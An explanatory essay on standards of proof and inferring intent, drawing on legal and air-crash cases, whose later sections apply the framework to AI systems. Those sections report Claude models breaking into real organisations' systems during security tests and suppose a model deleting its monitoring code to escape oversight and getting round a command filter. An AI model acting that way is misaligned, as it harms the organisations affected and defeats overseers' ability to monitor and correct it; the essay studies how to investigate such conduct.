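# Standards of proof for attributing intent: probable cause, preponderance and reasonable doubt

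## What a standard of proof is and who applies which

A standard of proof is the strength of evidence that a decision-maker requires before accepting a claim for a given purpose. Police officers, accident investigators, licensing boards and courts may all examine the same event but require different strengths of evidence because they use their findings for different purposes. These differences matter a great deal for claims about what somebody knew or meant to do. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so a finding of intent usually rests on inference from what the person did, said and could see at the time.

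In an invented case, a train operator on an American commuter line breaks the seal on a switch and turns off the automatic train stop, the device that brakes a train when it passes a red signal. Nine minutes later, his train runs a red signal and hits a stationary train, injuring fourteen passengers. The event recorder shows when he threw the switch. He says the device had braked the train twice that morning on a clear track and he thought it was broken. A colleague says he was late and furious with the dispatcher.

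A federal accident investigator wants to know what caused the collision and how to prevent the next one. If a worn sensor kept tripping the brakes and operators all along the line routinely switched the device off, that habit may be the investigator's most useful finding. An injured passenger who sues asks a civil court whether the operator or his employer owes her money, which will probably depend on whether he took reasonable care. A prosecutor asks a criminal court whether the operator committed a particular crime, and most serious crimes include a state of mind in their definition. The investigator and the two courts may examine the same recorder, hear from the same colleague and reach answers that sound contradictory without any of them making an error.

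### The standard and the burden

According to Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, legal systems use a standard of proof to set how much evidence a judge or jury needs to accept a factual claim and act on it, and to distribute the errors that follow from acting under uncertainty. A strict standard produces fewer false positives (findings of intent where there was none) but more false negatives (failures to find intent that was there). Dei Vecchi also argues that evidence alone cannot determine how much evidence is enough. Someone has to judge how bad it would be to act on the claim if it were false, and that judgment depends on the action.

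The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof and determines which side loses if the evidence does not meet that standard. Suppose the passenger's suit depends on whether the train stop was faulty, and the evidence on this point is evenly balanced. She loses if she has to prove that the device worked, but under the same standard the operator loses if he has to prove that it was broken. If the burden stays with her, evidence that makes her account somewhat more likely than his is enough under the ordinary civil rule but not under a stricter one.

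In American law on contested wills, the standard of proof varies independently of which side carries the burden. *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof* (Vars, 2010) reports that New York makes the person presenting a will prove that the deceased had the mental capacity to make it, while most states make the challenger prove that the deceased lacked it. Most states apply the ordinary civil standard whichever side carries the burden. Kansas, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and a few others require stronger proof, and Louisiana for a time required challengers to prove incapacity beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal convictions.

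The standard of proof and the side that must meet it can both change within a single trial. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, includes a defence for people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. The defendant has to prove that defence by the ordinary civil standard. If the train operator produced a regulator's bulletin that wrongly permitted crews to switch off the device, the jury would hold him to a lower standard than the prosecution.

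### Preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, and reasonable doubt

Civil courts normally decide by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. English law calls this the balance of probabilities. If the passenger meets this standard, the court can order the operator or his employer to compensate her, but it cannot convict him of a crime or send him to prison.

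Courts do not always use "preponderance" as it is defined. Vars describes a case in which the Illinois Supreme Court overturned a jury verdict because the trial judge had told jurors that a "slight preponderance" was enough, although a slight preponderance is, taken literally, still a preponderance. The same court wrote elsewhere that evidence of a dead person's incapacity "must clearly preponderate", which looks like a higher standard with the same name.

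Clear and convincing evidence is a US standard between preponderance and reasonable doubt. The wording varies from state to state ("clear, satisfying, and convincing" in Kansas; "clear, strong, and compelling" in Pennsylvania), and Vars quotes a federal appeals court that could place it only "somewhere in between". Courts and boards use it when a person could lose something more important than money. Open Casebook's *Probable Cause* gives the loss of one's children or of a licensed livelihood as typical examples. The operator might therefore face a third proceeding, before a board seeking to revoke his licence to drive trains, though not every state holds its licensing boards to this standard. A finding against him there would end his career but not imprison him.

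Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means that the fact-finder must be sure of guilt before convicting. A conviction permits punishment, including prison. Dei Vecchi notes the usual rationale for the standard, a moral judgment that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. An acquittal means only that the prosecutor did not meet this standard, and the jurors may well think that the operator probably did what the prosecutor alleged.

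The philosopher Larry Laudan, whose work Dei Vecchi examines, collected American judges' explanations of reasonable doubt to juries and found that they do not agree. Some judges described it as a doubt that would make a prudent person hesitate to act, others as any doubt for which a juror could give a reason. Some spoke of an "abiding conviction" of guilt, some of high probability, and some thought the phrase needed no explanation. Laudan's deeper complaint was that most of these formulas describe a feeling in the juror without specifying what kind of evidence is needed. Dei Vecchi disputes other parts of Laudan's case, in particular his claim that the standard lets too many guilty people go free. The complaint about wording still has some force, because two conscientious juries given different explanations could hear the same evidence about the train operator and reach different verdicts.

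### Two meanings of "probable cause"

Accident investigators use "probable cause" to mean the cause of an event, while police officers use it to mean grounds for arresting or searching someone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent others. Its five members vote on the finding (NTSB, 2024). Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the proceedings have "no adverse parties" and are not held to determine anybody's "rights, liabilities, or blame". The "parties" to an NTSB investigation are organisations that lend technical expertise.

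The Board's investigation has no opposing sides, so nobody bears a burden of proof in the courtroom sense of losing if the evidence runs out. In the train case, the Board might find that the probable cause was the operator disabling the train stop, with the company's failure to repair a faulty sensor as a contributing factor. That finding would support a recommendation to redesign the switch or inspect sensors more often. The Board would leave open whether the operator had been angry, careless or honestly mistaken, unless the answer affected how to prevent a repeat.

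The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause before a judge issues a warrant. Officers also need it to make an arrest without a warrant, and prosecutors need it to take a felony charge forward. The leading decision is *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a couple, Sue and Lance Gates. The writer claimed that Sue would drive to Florida and fly home, and that Lance would fly down and bring the car back loaded with drugs. A detective found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents watched Lance arrive, spend the night in a room registered to Susan Gates, and drive north the next morning with an unidentified woman. On that basis a judge issued a search warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

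The Illinois courts threw the evidence out because the letter failed a two-part test of an informant's reliability. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone would not have been enough, but it abandoned the test and upheld the warrant based on all the circumstances, even though the letter was wrong about one detail (Sue came home by car instead of flying). It held that a judge need only find "a fair probability that contraband or evidence of a crime will be found" in the place to be searched. The Court added that standards such as preponderance and reasonable doubt, useful in formal trials, "have no place" in a decision to issue a warrant.

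Arrests work similarly. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), an officer stopped a car for speeding and found $763 in rolled-up cash in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the rear armrest. None of the three men inside would say who owned the cash or drugs, so he arrested all three. Pringle, the front-seat passenger, later confessed and said the others had not known about the drugs, and the police released them. Maryland's highest court held that the officer had lacked probable cause to arrest Pringle because nothing specific connected him to the cocaine. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that an officer could reasonably infer that any or all of the men knew of the drugs and controlled them.

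The Court restated the core of probable cause as "a reasonable ground for belief of guilt" and required that the belief be about the particular person. It contrasted the small car with an earlier case in which police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers, which the Court had not allowed. Even so, the threshold is low enough that an officer could lawfully arrest three people, two of whom the police released within hours.

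The justices have declined to put a number on how low the threshold for probable cause is. In *Gates* they thought a precise number "may not be helpful", and in *Pringle* they called the standard "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Lower courts have concluded that probable cause can exist where guilt is less likely than not. *Getting Beyond Intuition* (2013), a law review article, gives the usual reasons for not setting a number: officers need room to use their experience, a percentage would create a "false sense of precision", and judges may be "afraid of math". The article argues that the advantages of leaving the standard unquantified nearly disappear in some kinds of cases.

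The recorder data and the colleague's account might justify arresting the train operator within a day, long before the NTSB votes. The arrest would not establish what caused the collision. A later finding that his act was the probable cause of the collision would not establish a crime, because a crime would normally also require proof of his state of mind.

### Four grades of mental state

A standard of proof fixes how strong the evidence must be. The definition of the offence fixes what the evidence has to show, including the defendant's state of mind. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* distinguishes four grades, and England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose provisions on the subject bear its influence. Applied to the collision, they come out as follows:

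- *Purpose*: the operator switched off the train stop because he wanted the trains to collide.
- *Knowledge*: he did not necessarily want a collision, but he was aware that one was practically certain to follow.
- *Recklessness*: he was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a collision and consciously disregarded it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have behaved.
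- *Negligence*: he was unaware of that risk but should have been aware of it, and his failure to see it was a gross departure from reasonable care.

Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who proves purpose has also proved recklessness. In the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely", which is narrower than everyday usage. A mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind the offence requires. An operator who sincerely believed a switch only silenced an alarm did not know he was disabling the brakes, though a jury might still find him negligent.

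Under the Code, a person can "know" a fact by being aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. This definition describes the defendant's state of mind at the time, while the standard of proof sets how sure the jury must be that he had that state of mind. To convict the operator of an offence that requires him to have known that a train was standing ahead, jurors would have to be sure that he thought it highly probable. Thinking it highly probable that he knew would not be enough.

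### The same question about AI systems

AI systems now take long sequences of actions on real computers. When one does harm, its developer has to decide whether the system knew what it was doing. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. More than a month later, after a fuller investigation, it judged that the same behaviour reflected misalignment.

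The terms *misalignment* and *mistake* come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). In the paper, a harmful act is misalignment if the AI system knew that the act went against what its users or developers wanted and went ahead. It is a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has taught the system to believe, honestly, that a harmful act is good. An act can count as misalignment even if the system hides nothing.

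The right response to a model's harmful action depends on what the model was trying to do. The 2026 essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger, more expensive protection. The deletion looks the same in both cases, so the company has to investigate why it happened and decide how much evidence of intent to require before paying for that protection.

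The division into misalignment and mistake is coarser than the *Model Penal Code*'s. It is based on knowledge and has no separate category for a system that registers a risk of harm and proceeds anyway. Anthropic eventually found two faults in its models, and one was roughly of this kind: a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, which the company called "recklessness".

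## How investigators and courts reached different verdicts on the same events

Two accident agencies, a police force, two courts in Singapore and a jury in California all considered why a nearly new SilkAir Boeing dived into an Indonesian river in good weather in 1997. Their answers ranged from a deliberate act by the captain to a faulty rudder part. Most of this disagreement had causes other than different standards of proof.

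### What an accident inquiry is for

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating international air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. According to the Singapore High Court's *Beryl Claire Clarke v Silkair (Singapore) Private Limited* (2001), the sole aim of an inquiry under these rules is to prevent accidents, as it is for the NTSB. The country where the aircraft came down normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that made, registered or operated the aircraft can send representatives.

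An agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them can publish a report that names no cause. It can also stop once it knows enough to prevent a repeat, even if nobody can explain why a pilot acted as he did. A court hearing a claim for damages must rule for one side or the other, however poor the evidence.

The United States keeps the two kinds of finding apart by statute. Under 49 USC 1154(b), nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. The Board's regulations apply the bar to its conclusions, including probable cause, but let juries see its investigators' factual reports on matters such as wreckage and recorder data. One good reason to exclude the conclusions is that the airlines and manufacturers that lend the Board their engineers would probably be less frank if its opinion could decide a lawsuit against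 them. Another is that the Board reaches its conclusions without the cross-examination a trial provides. The drawback is that an American jury may have to decide why an aircraft crashed without hearing what the agency that spent years on the question concluded.

Under another statute, 49 USC 1131, the Board's investigation of an accident normally takes priority over those of other federal agencies. The Board must give up that priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. This is a low standard, since it requires only an indication that a crime was a possible cause, but it seems reasonable for a decision about who leads an investigation, which does not determine guilt. The Board may continue its own inquiry after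 the FBI takes the lead.

The US National Transportation Safety Board kept the lead in investigating EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 that crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts in October 1999, killing all 217 people aboard. Its 2002 report found that the aircraft left cruising flight and hit the ocean because of control inputs by the relief first officer, a co-pilot who takes over for part of a long flight, but did not determine why he made them. Egypt's investigators rejected the finding and argued for a mechanical fault. The Board could complete its report without establishing the co-pilot's reason, but a prosecutor would have needed to establish it to prove murder.

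Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost thrust seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, and 260 people died, including 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the two engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position about a second apart. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The Bureau did not identify the speakers, explain how the switches had moved or name a cause.

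That same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the captain had probably moved the switches, citing unnamed people familiar with American officials' early assessment. No agency had made that finding, and the Bureau publicly objected to selective and unverified reporting.

### SilkAir Flight 185

On 19 December 1997, SilkAir Flight MI 185, a Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore, went into a dive while cruising at 35,000 feet over Sumatra. According to the Singapore High Court, radar showed it falling to 19,500 feet in about half a minute before it disappeared from the screen. It crashed into the Musi River, killing all 104 people aboard. Neither pilot had sent a distress call. The cockpit voice recorder had stopped about seven minutes before the dive and the flight data recorder less than a minute before it, so investigators had no record of what the pilots said or did at the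 end.

#### The investigators and the police

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee led the inquiry. Salvage crews worked in a strong tidal current with poor visibility, and according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Clarke Beryl Claire and Others v SilkAir (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2002) they recovered 73 per cent of the wreckage, some of it unusable. In August 1999 the Committee disclosed that the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down, was in a nose-down position different from the last one recorded. Someone in the cockpit might have moved it there. The Committee concluded in its final report of December 2000 that the technical investigation had "yielded no evidence to explain the cause of the accident".

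The NTSB, which had taken part because the aircraft was American-made, disagreed. In a letter dated three days before the final report, its acting chairman wrote that no mechanical failure had contributed to the crash, which "can be explained by intentional pilot action". He considered the flight path consistent with someone holding the nose down by hand, and said the evidence suggested that someone had disconnected the voice recorder on purpose. He also believed that the pilots could have recovered from the dive but had not tried, and that the captain was more likely than the first officer to have pushed the nose down.

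The letter's wording is cautious, because an event that intentional action can explain may also have other explanations. The Singapore Court of Appeal later summarised the letter as suggesting that intentional action was the "likely" cause, which is a stronger claim. The Indonesian Committee acknowledged that others might draw different conclusions from the same facts, and printed the letter and its own reply in an appendix.

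In August 1999, when the stabiliser finding set off speculation about a deliberate crash, Singapore's representative on the inquiry went to the Singapore police. Detectives searched the crew's careers and personal lives for a motive and found no evidence of suicidal tendencies or of a reason to crash the aircraft. The captain, Tsu Way Ming, had lost money on shares but was still worth more than $580,000. One of his insurance policies was due to start on the day of the crash, but he did not know that.

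The police investigated a narrower question than the accident agencies did. The lack of a motive makes a deliberate dive less likely, but it does not establish who or what moved the controls.

#### The Singapore courts

Relatives of six of the dead sued SilkAir in Singapore. Two versions of the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on air travel, limited an airline's liability to about US$10,000 or US$20,000 per passenger, depending on the ticket. To exceed the limit under the original version, the families had to prove wilful misconduct. Under the amended version, they had to prove that the pilots intended to cause damage, or were reckless and knew that damage would probably result. They argued that a deliberate dive was the "irresistible inference" from the evidence.

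In October 2001 the trial judge at the Singapore High Court rejected that argument. The families' experts and Boeing's simulator tests both relied on radar data that Boeing and the NTSB had corrected. If the corrected figures were right, the aircraft had flown faster than any witness thought it could. The judge also found it unproved that anyone had switched off the recorders, or that the pilots had failed to attempt a recovery.

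He then turned to the pilots. The voice recorder had captured two hours of cordial conversation between them, and the captain had been organising a birthday party for his father, planned for two days after the date of the crash. The families' accident investigator had said that such human factors mattered, but admitted under cross-examination that he had given them little thought because he understood his brief to be the operational side of the report.

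Six months before the crash, the captain had pulled out the circuit breaker of a cockpit voice recorder, and SilkAir had removed him as an instructor for it. The families cited the incident as evidence against him, but the Singapore Court of Appeal thought they overstated it. He had pulled the breaker on the ground before take-off, after telling his co-pilot, because he wanted to preserve a conversation about an earlier flight that was under inquiry. He had also checked that the aircraft would be safe without the recorder. The incident shows that he could have disabled a recorder on the last flight, but his reason was so specific to that earlier occasion that it is weak evidence that he did.

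The judge gave the NTSB credit for its experience, but noted that it had revised its conclusions about a few earlier crashes when new evidence appeared. None of its staff testified, so nobody could answer the criticisms SilkAir's experts made of its conclusions in this case.

The appeal judges upheld the decision in May 2002. They held that one could not say "even on a balance of probabilities" that anything the pilots did with the controls had caused the crash. They also thought the families had misunderstood what they had to prove. The families tried to show that their explanation was more probable than each of the airline's, when they had to show that it was more probably true than not.

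Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the captain dived on purpose, a 25 per cent chance of mechanical failure, a 20 per cent chance that the pilots mishandled an emergency descent, and a 15 per cent chance of something nobody has thought of. The deliberate dive is the most likely explanation, but it is still more likely false than true, so a claimant who has to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence loses.

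SilkAir's own explanations did no better. The trial judge found that the airline had not proved mechanical failure, loss of cabin pressure or a false warning of pressure loss. This did not hurt SilkAir, because it had no burden to prove anything. The Singapore Court of Appeal described the actual cause as "anyone's guess" and acknowledged that the outcome would frustrate the families, but refused to offer "what may be a false sense of closure". (It also thought that serious allegations need a higher degree of probability within the civil standard, a view that English courts have since abandoned.)

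Even proof of a deliberate dive might not have been enough. The treaties held the airline responsible for an employee's misconduct only if he was acting within the scope of his employment, and the appeal judges agreed with SilkAir that suicide and murder fall outside it. The families therefore had to prove a state of mind bad enough to lift the liability limit, in an act that still counted as part of the pilot's job. The judges ruled on whether the families had proved this, and only indirectly on whether the captain crashed the plane.

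#### The Los Angeles jury

Some of the relatives had also sued Boeing and several parts makers in the United States, alleging that the aircraft was defective. SilkAir's lawyers pointed out that this contradicted the case against their client. The airline's side was little more consistent, since its own insurer was suing Boeing and blaming either the rudder controls or a design defect elsewhere in the aircraft. The appeal judges remarked that it would be strange if the same side persuaded courts in two countries to reach opposite conclusions.

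In 2004 a Los Angeles jury did blame the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Rudder actuator supplier to fight verdict over 737 crash* reports that the jury awarded the families $43 million against Parker-Hannifin, which supplied the actuator that moves the rudder. Boeing had settled before the trial and provided only videotaped testimony. Parker used radar traces of the descent to argue that somebody must have deliberately flown the aircraft into the ground.

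Parker, which lost the case and called the verdict "unbelievable", told FlightGlobal that the NTSB's findings were not admissible. The company had an interest in making the verdict look uninformed. If its claim is correct, the jurors heard the case for a deliberate dive from a company with millions of dollars at stake and did not learn that the federal accident agency had taken much the same view. The statutory bar would explain the exclusion, although the NTSB had given its view in a letter to a foreign agency, not in an accident report of its own.

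The Los Angeles verdict is hard to reconcile with the technical inquiry. Indonesia's investigators had found no sign that the main rudder power control unit malfunctioned before impact. They had also reported that, at least in the simulator, the pilots could have recovered by hand from any single failure of the main flight controls. The verdict contradicts the NTSB, which had ruled out mechanical failure, but it does not strictly contradict the Singapore judgments, since a court can find intent unproved without ruling out a faulty rudder.

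### Maughan: one inquest and two standards

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020) provides a much cleaner comparison. James Maughan, a prisoner with a history of mental illness, died by hanging in his cell in an English prison in July 2016. He had been agitated the evening before and had threatened to harm himself.

In England and Wales, a coroner holds an inquest to establish who has died and how, when and where. A jury sits for some deaths, including violent or unnatural deaths in custody. There is no prosecution or defence. The jury can record a "short-form" conclusion of a word or two, such as "accident" or "suicide", and can add or substitute a brief narrative. A conclusion of suicide requires that the person took his own life and intended to die. In Maughan's case, intention was hard to establish because he might have expected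 someone to find and rescue him.

A note on the official form required the criminal standard for a short-form conclusion of suicide or unlawful killing, but only the balance of probabilities for every other conclusion, including a narrative. After hearing the evidence in October 2017, the coroner decided that there was not enough evidence for a jury to be sure that Maughan had intended to die. He therefore did not let the jurors consider the short-form conclusion of suicide. Instead, he gave them written questions to answer on the balance of probabilities, including whether Maughan had intended the outcome to be fatal. They found it "more likely than not" that he had.

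The coroner asked about Maughan's intent because the jurors also had to decide whether mistakes by prison staff had contributed to his death, and the answer depended partly on what he wanted. They believed he intended to end his life, and found that greater vigilance would therefore probably not have saved him.

The jurors never had to say whether they were sure, because the coroner decided that for them by ruling on what the evidence could support. The comparison is therefore between a coroner's ruling and a jury's finding on the same question, after the same four days of evidence.

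#### The brother's challenge

Maughan's brother Thomas asked the courts to declare the narrative unlawful. He argued that the law required the criminal standard for suicide, and that the jury had in effect reached a suicide verdict on a lower one. In *Maughan v. HM Senior Coroner* (2018), the High Court judges agreed that the narrative was a conclusion of suicide, whether or not it used the word, and called it "sophistry" to pretend otherwise. But they rejected his claim about the criminal standard, which in their view should never have applied to suicide at inquests. The ruling allowed every inquest in England and Wales to find suicide on the lower standard, the kind of finding Thomas had tried to stop.

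The judges reasoned that the standard of proof depends on the type of proceeding, not the type of fact. Criminal courts require stronger proof because a conviction can deprive someone of their liberty. Civil findings can also do great harm. A finding of sexual abuse, for example, can lead a family court to take a man's children into care. English law nevertheless uses a single civil standard for simplicity and consistency, with rare exceptions such as proceedings that could send someone to prison.

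The Court of Appeal agreed about suicide in 2019 but kept the criminal standard for unlawful killing. The case then went to the Supreme Court.

#### Three judges against two

The UK Supreme Court upheld the lower standard for suicide by three votes to two and extended it to unlawful killing. Lady Arden, who gave the leading judgment, started from the rule that civil proceedings use the civil standard. She thought it incoherent for one inquest to apply different standards to different conclusions. In her view, the higher standard for suicide came from a time when suicide was a crime and carried a heavy stigma, and the reason for it disappeared when Parliament abolished the crime in 1961.

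She also considered the purpose of inquests. She reasoned that society needs accurate figures to understand why people kill themselves and to prevent further deaths, and that a criminal standard would leave some suicides uncounted. Lord Carnwath agreed, stressing that an inquest establishes facts and does not apportion guilt.

Extending the rule to unlawful killing was a bolder step, because that conclusion can point to a living suspect. The jury may not name anyone as criminally liable, but people who know the facts may still work out who is meant. Lady Arden replied that a narrative conclusion can already implicate someone on the lower standard, and that the public would understand the difference between an inquest and a criminal trial.

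Lord Kerr dissented, and Lord Reed, the court's president, agreed with him. Lord Kerr read the note on the official form as law that only new legislation could change, while the majority read it as a description of what judges had already decided. He also defended the use of two standards, arguing that a narrative recounts the evidence, whereas a verdict of suicide is a "solemn pronouncement" with effects of its own. He quoted a warning from an older judgment that reaching a verdict of suicide too readily "oppresses the living and demeans the dead".

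He cited civil cases in which courts had required something close to the criminal standard, including orders that ban people from football matches. The consequences for the person were serious enough to justify it, and he thought the same was true of suicide.

The judges' disagreement about legislation matters little outside English law. Their other disagreement, about whether a label can need more proof than the facts that make it true, is more general. Lord Kerr has a point that the word "suicide" can affect a family's standing in its religious community, or an insurance payment, in ways that a careful paragraph about the evidence may not. But the jury had already found that Maughan hanged himself deliberately and probably meant to die, so withholding the word would not have protected his family from anyone who read the narrative. It would also have kept his death out of any count based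 on short-form conclusions, which was Lady Arden's concern.

### What happened to the suicide figures

The lower standard took effect with the High Court's judgment on 26 July 2018. If coroners had been recording open conclusions when they thought suicide likely but were not sure, they should have started recording some such deaths as suicides after the change. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the suicide figures for England and Wales, has looked for that effect.

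ONS (2025) concluded that lowering the standard of proof probably increased the number of deaths registered as suicides, but not by enough to break the continuity of statistics going back to 1981. In 2020, the ONS had reported a significant rise in registered suicide rates but did not attribute it to the legal change, because the rise began before the standard was lowered. It recommended further monitoring. In both studies, the ONS found a clearer change in how coroners classified deaths.

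The official suicide rate has always included both deaths from intentional self-harm and deaths from injury or poisoning where the coroner could not determine the person's intent. Moving a death from the undetermined group to the intentional group therefore doesn't change the headline figure. The rates for each group, per 100,000 people, were as follows.

| Year of registration | Intentional self-harm | Undetermined intent |
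|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

The intentional rate rose by 2.4 between 2017 and 2024, with the largest yearly increases in 2018 and 2019. The undetermined rate fell by 0.5 over the same period. Cases moving out of the undetermined group could therefore account for only about a fifth of the rise, assuming that group would otherwise have stayed the same size.

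Some of the remainder may be deaths that coroners would once have called accidents, but the ONS found little sign of that. The average yearly numbers of accidental hangings and poisonings both rose after the change, although such reclassification should have reduced them. The increase in poisonings probably reflects a general rise in drug deaths, which could hide some reclassification.

The intentional share of these deaths had been growing since 2001, long before the new rule. Some coroners began applying the lower standard in late 2017, while others waited for the court's ruling. Scotland, where the standard did not change, also recorded more probable suicides in 2018 and 2019. The figures support the view that the standard affected what coroners recorded, but they cannot show exactly how many verdicts it changed.

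### The Simpson trials

The best-known conflicting verdicts are probably those in the trials of O. J. Simpson, the former American football star. In October 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted him of murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. In February 1997 a civil jury held him liable for the killings, and the families won $33.5 million in damages. The California Court of Appeal upheld the civil judgment in *Rufo v. Simpson* (2001).

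The criminal and civil juries in the O.J. Simpson case heard different evidence, although people often use the case to illustrate the gap between reasonable doubt and preponderance. The killer had left bloody prints from a rare type of Bruno Magli shoe, and at the criminal trial the prosecution could not show that Simpson had owned a pair. Photographs of him wearing such shoes at a football game in 1993 emerged after the acquittal. Simpson had also exercised his right not to testify at the criminal trial, but the families' lawyers could question him under oath in the civil case. He denied owning the shoes, and the lawyers had the photographs to contradict him.

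The civil jury also applied a higher standard than preponderance. Most of the award was punitive damages, which California allows only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and the jurors found that there was. Nobody can tell from the verdicts whether the first jury would have convicted him if it had seen the photographs, or whether the second would have acquitted him under the criminal standard.

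### Sorting the disagreements by cause

Investigators and courts can reach different verdicts on the same event because they ask different questions, put the burden of proof on different sides, hear different evidence or apply different standards. Most of these cases have more than one of these causes.

| Verdicts compared | Question | Burden | Evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SilkAir: Indonesian Committee and NTSB | Same: the cause of the crash | None | Largely the same | None stated |
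| SilkAir: NTSB and Singapore courts | Cause of the crash; misconduct that lifts the liability limit | None; on the families | Different: no NTSB witness at trial | None stated; balance of probabilities |
| SilkAir: Singapore courts and Los Angeles jury | Pilots' misconduct; a faulty part | On the families both times, for opposite claims | Different | Same |
| Simpson: criminal and civil juries | Much the same: whether he killed them | On the prosecution; on the families | Different: photographs and his testimony | Reasonable doubt; preponderance, and clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages |
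| Maughan: coroner and jury | Same: whether he meant to die | None | Same | Criminal; civil |

The split between the Indonesian Committee and the NTSB is the hardest to classify. They had the same aim and much the same evidence, and neither had a burden of proof to meet. They may have just weighed the evidence differently. But the Committee may also have wanted positive evidence of a cause, while the NTSB accepted the best explanation left after ruling out mechanical failure. Neither agency stated how sure it had to be, so an outsider cannot tell whether they applied different standards or reached different judgments under the same one.

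In Singapore, the burden of proof probably mattered more than the standard of proof. The judges thought nobody knew why the aircraft had dived, so the families, who bore the burden, lost. If SilkAir had had to prove that its pilots did not crash the aircraft deliberately, it would probably have lost on the same evidence.

The standard of proof cannot explain the different results in Singapore and Los Angeles, because both cases were civil and used the same standard. The families sued different defendants and had to prove different things, and the Los Angeles jury heard different evidence. In the Simpson case, both the standard and the evidence differed between the criminal and civil trials, so it is impossible to tell from the verdicts how much each contributed.

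*Maughan* is the only one of these cases in which just the standard of proof differed. The coroner and the jury heard the same witnesses and considered Maughan's intention, and neither side had to prove anything. Under the rules then in force, the coroner could be right to withhold a verdict of suicide while the jury was right to find that Maughan had probably meant to die.

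## Separating the act, the knowledge and the purpose in an allegation of intent

The allegation that the SilkAir captain deliberately crashed his aircraft combined three claims: that he pushed the nose down, that he knew the aircraft would crash, and that he wanted it to. The NTSB relied heavily on the flight path, which is evidence about the first claim. The Singapore police investigated the third by looking for a motive.

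An allegation against an AI system also combines several claims. Before concluding that a model deleted its monitoring code deliberately, in the sense that would alarm a safety team, an investigator needs evidence for each of the following:

- *Act*: the model deleted the code.
- *Knowledge*: it understood that its users or developers did not want it to.
- *Purpose*: it acted for a goal of its own, and not out of confusion, role-play or obedience to an ambiguous instruction.
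- *Disposition*: it would do the same kind of thing in other situations.

The whole allegation cannot be more probable than the least probable of these claims. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a harmful act and the knowledge that it was unwanted are enough for misalignment, but the company needs to know the model's purpose and disposition to decide what to fix. If the model would delete the code only after one oddly worded prompt, changing the prompt might fix the problem.

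### How the claims compare with the legal grades

| Claim about the AI system | Closest idea in criminal law | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The prohibited act, apart from any state of mind | Somebody else's prompt may have supplied much of the plan |
| Knowledge | Knowledge, or recklessness if the system registered only a risk | Knowing what an act does differs from knowing that somebody objects |
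| Purpose | Purpose | A person can act purposely for somebody else's goal |
| Disposition | None of the four grades | A court normally judges one act, not what the defendant would do elsewhere |

An AI agent can know that a command deletes a file and still be wrong about whether anyone minds, so an investigator also has to establish what the agent understood about people's wishes. Criminal law requires a similar inquiry for a few offences, such as theft, where a sincere belief that the owner consented can be a defence.

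Purpose in criminal law corresponds only loosely to an AI model having a goal of its own. A hired killer acts purposely even though the plan is his client's, but an AI agent that does harm because a user asked for it is not pursuing its own goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls this "harmful compliance", and uses "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of purpose is also proof of knowledge, but a model can have a goal of its own without realising that its users would object to how it pursues that goal.

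American criminal courts generally exclude evidence that the defendant is the kind of person who would commit the crime. A company investigating a model has good reason to want such evidence, because many copies of the model may be working in other situations. It can also get this evidence more easily than a court could, by running the model again.

### How model forensics works

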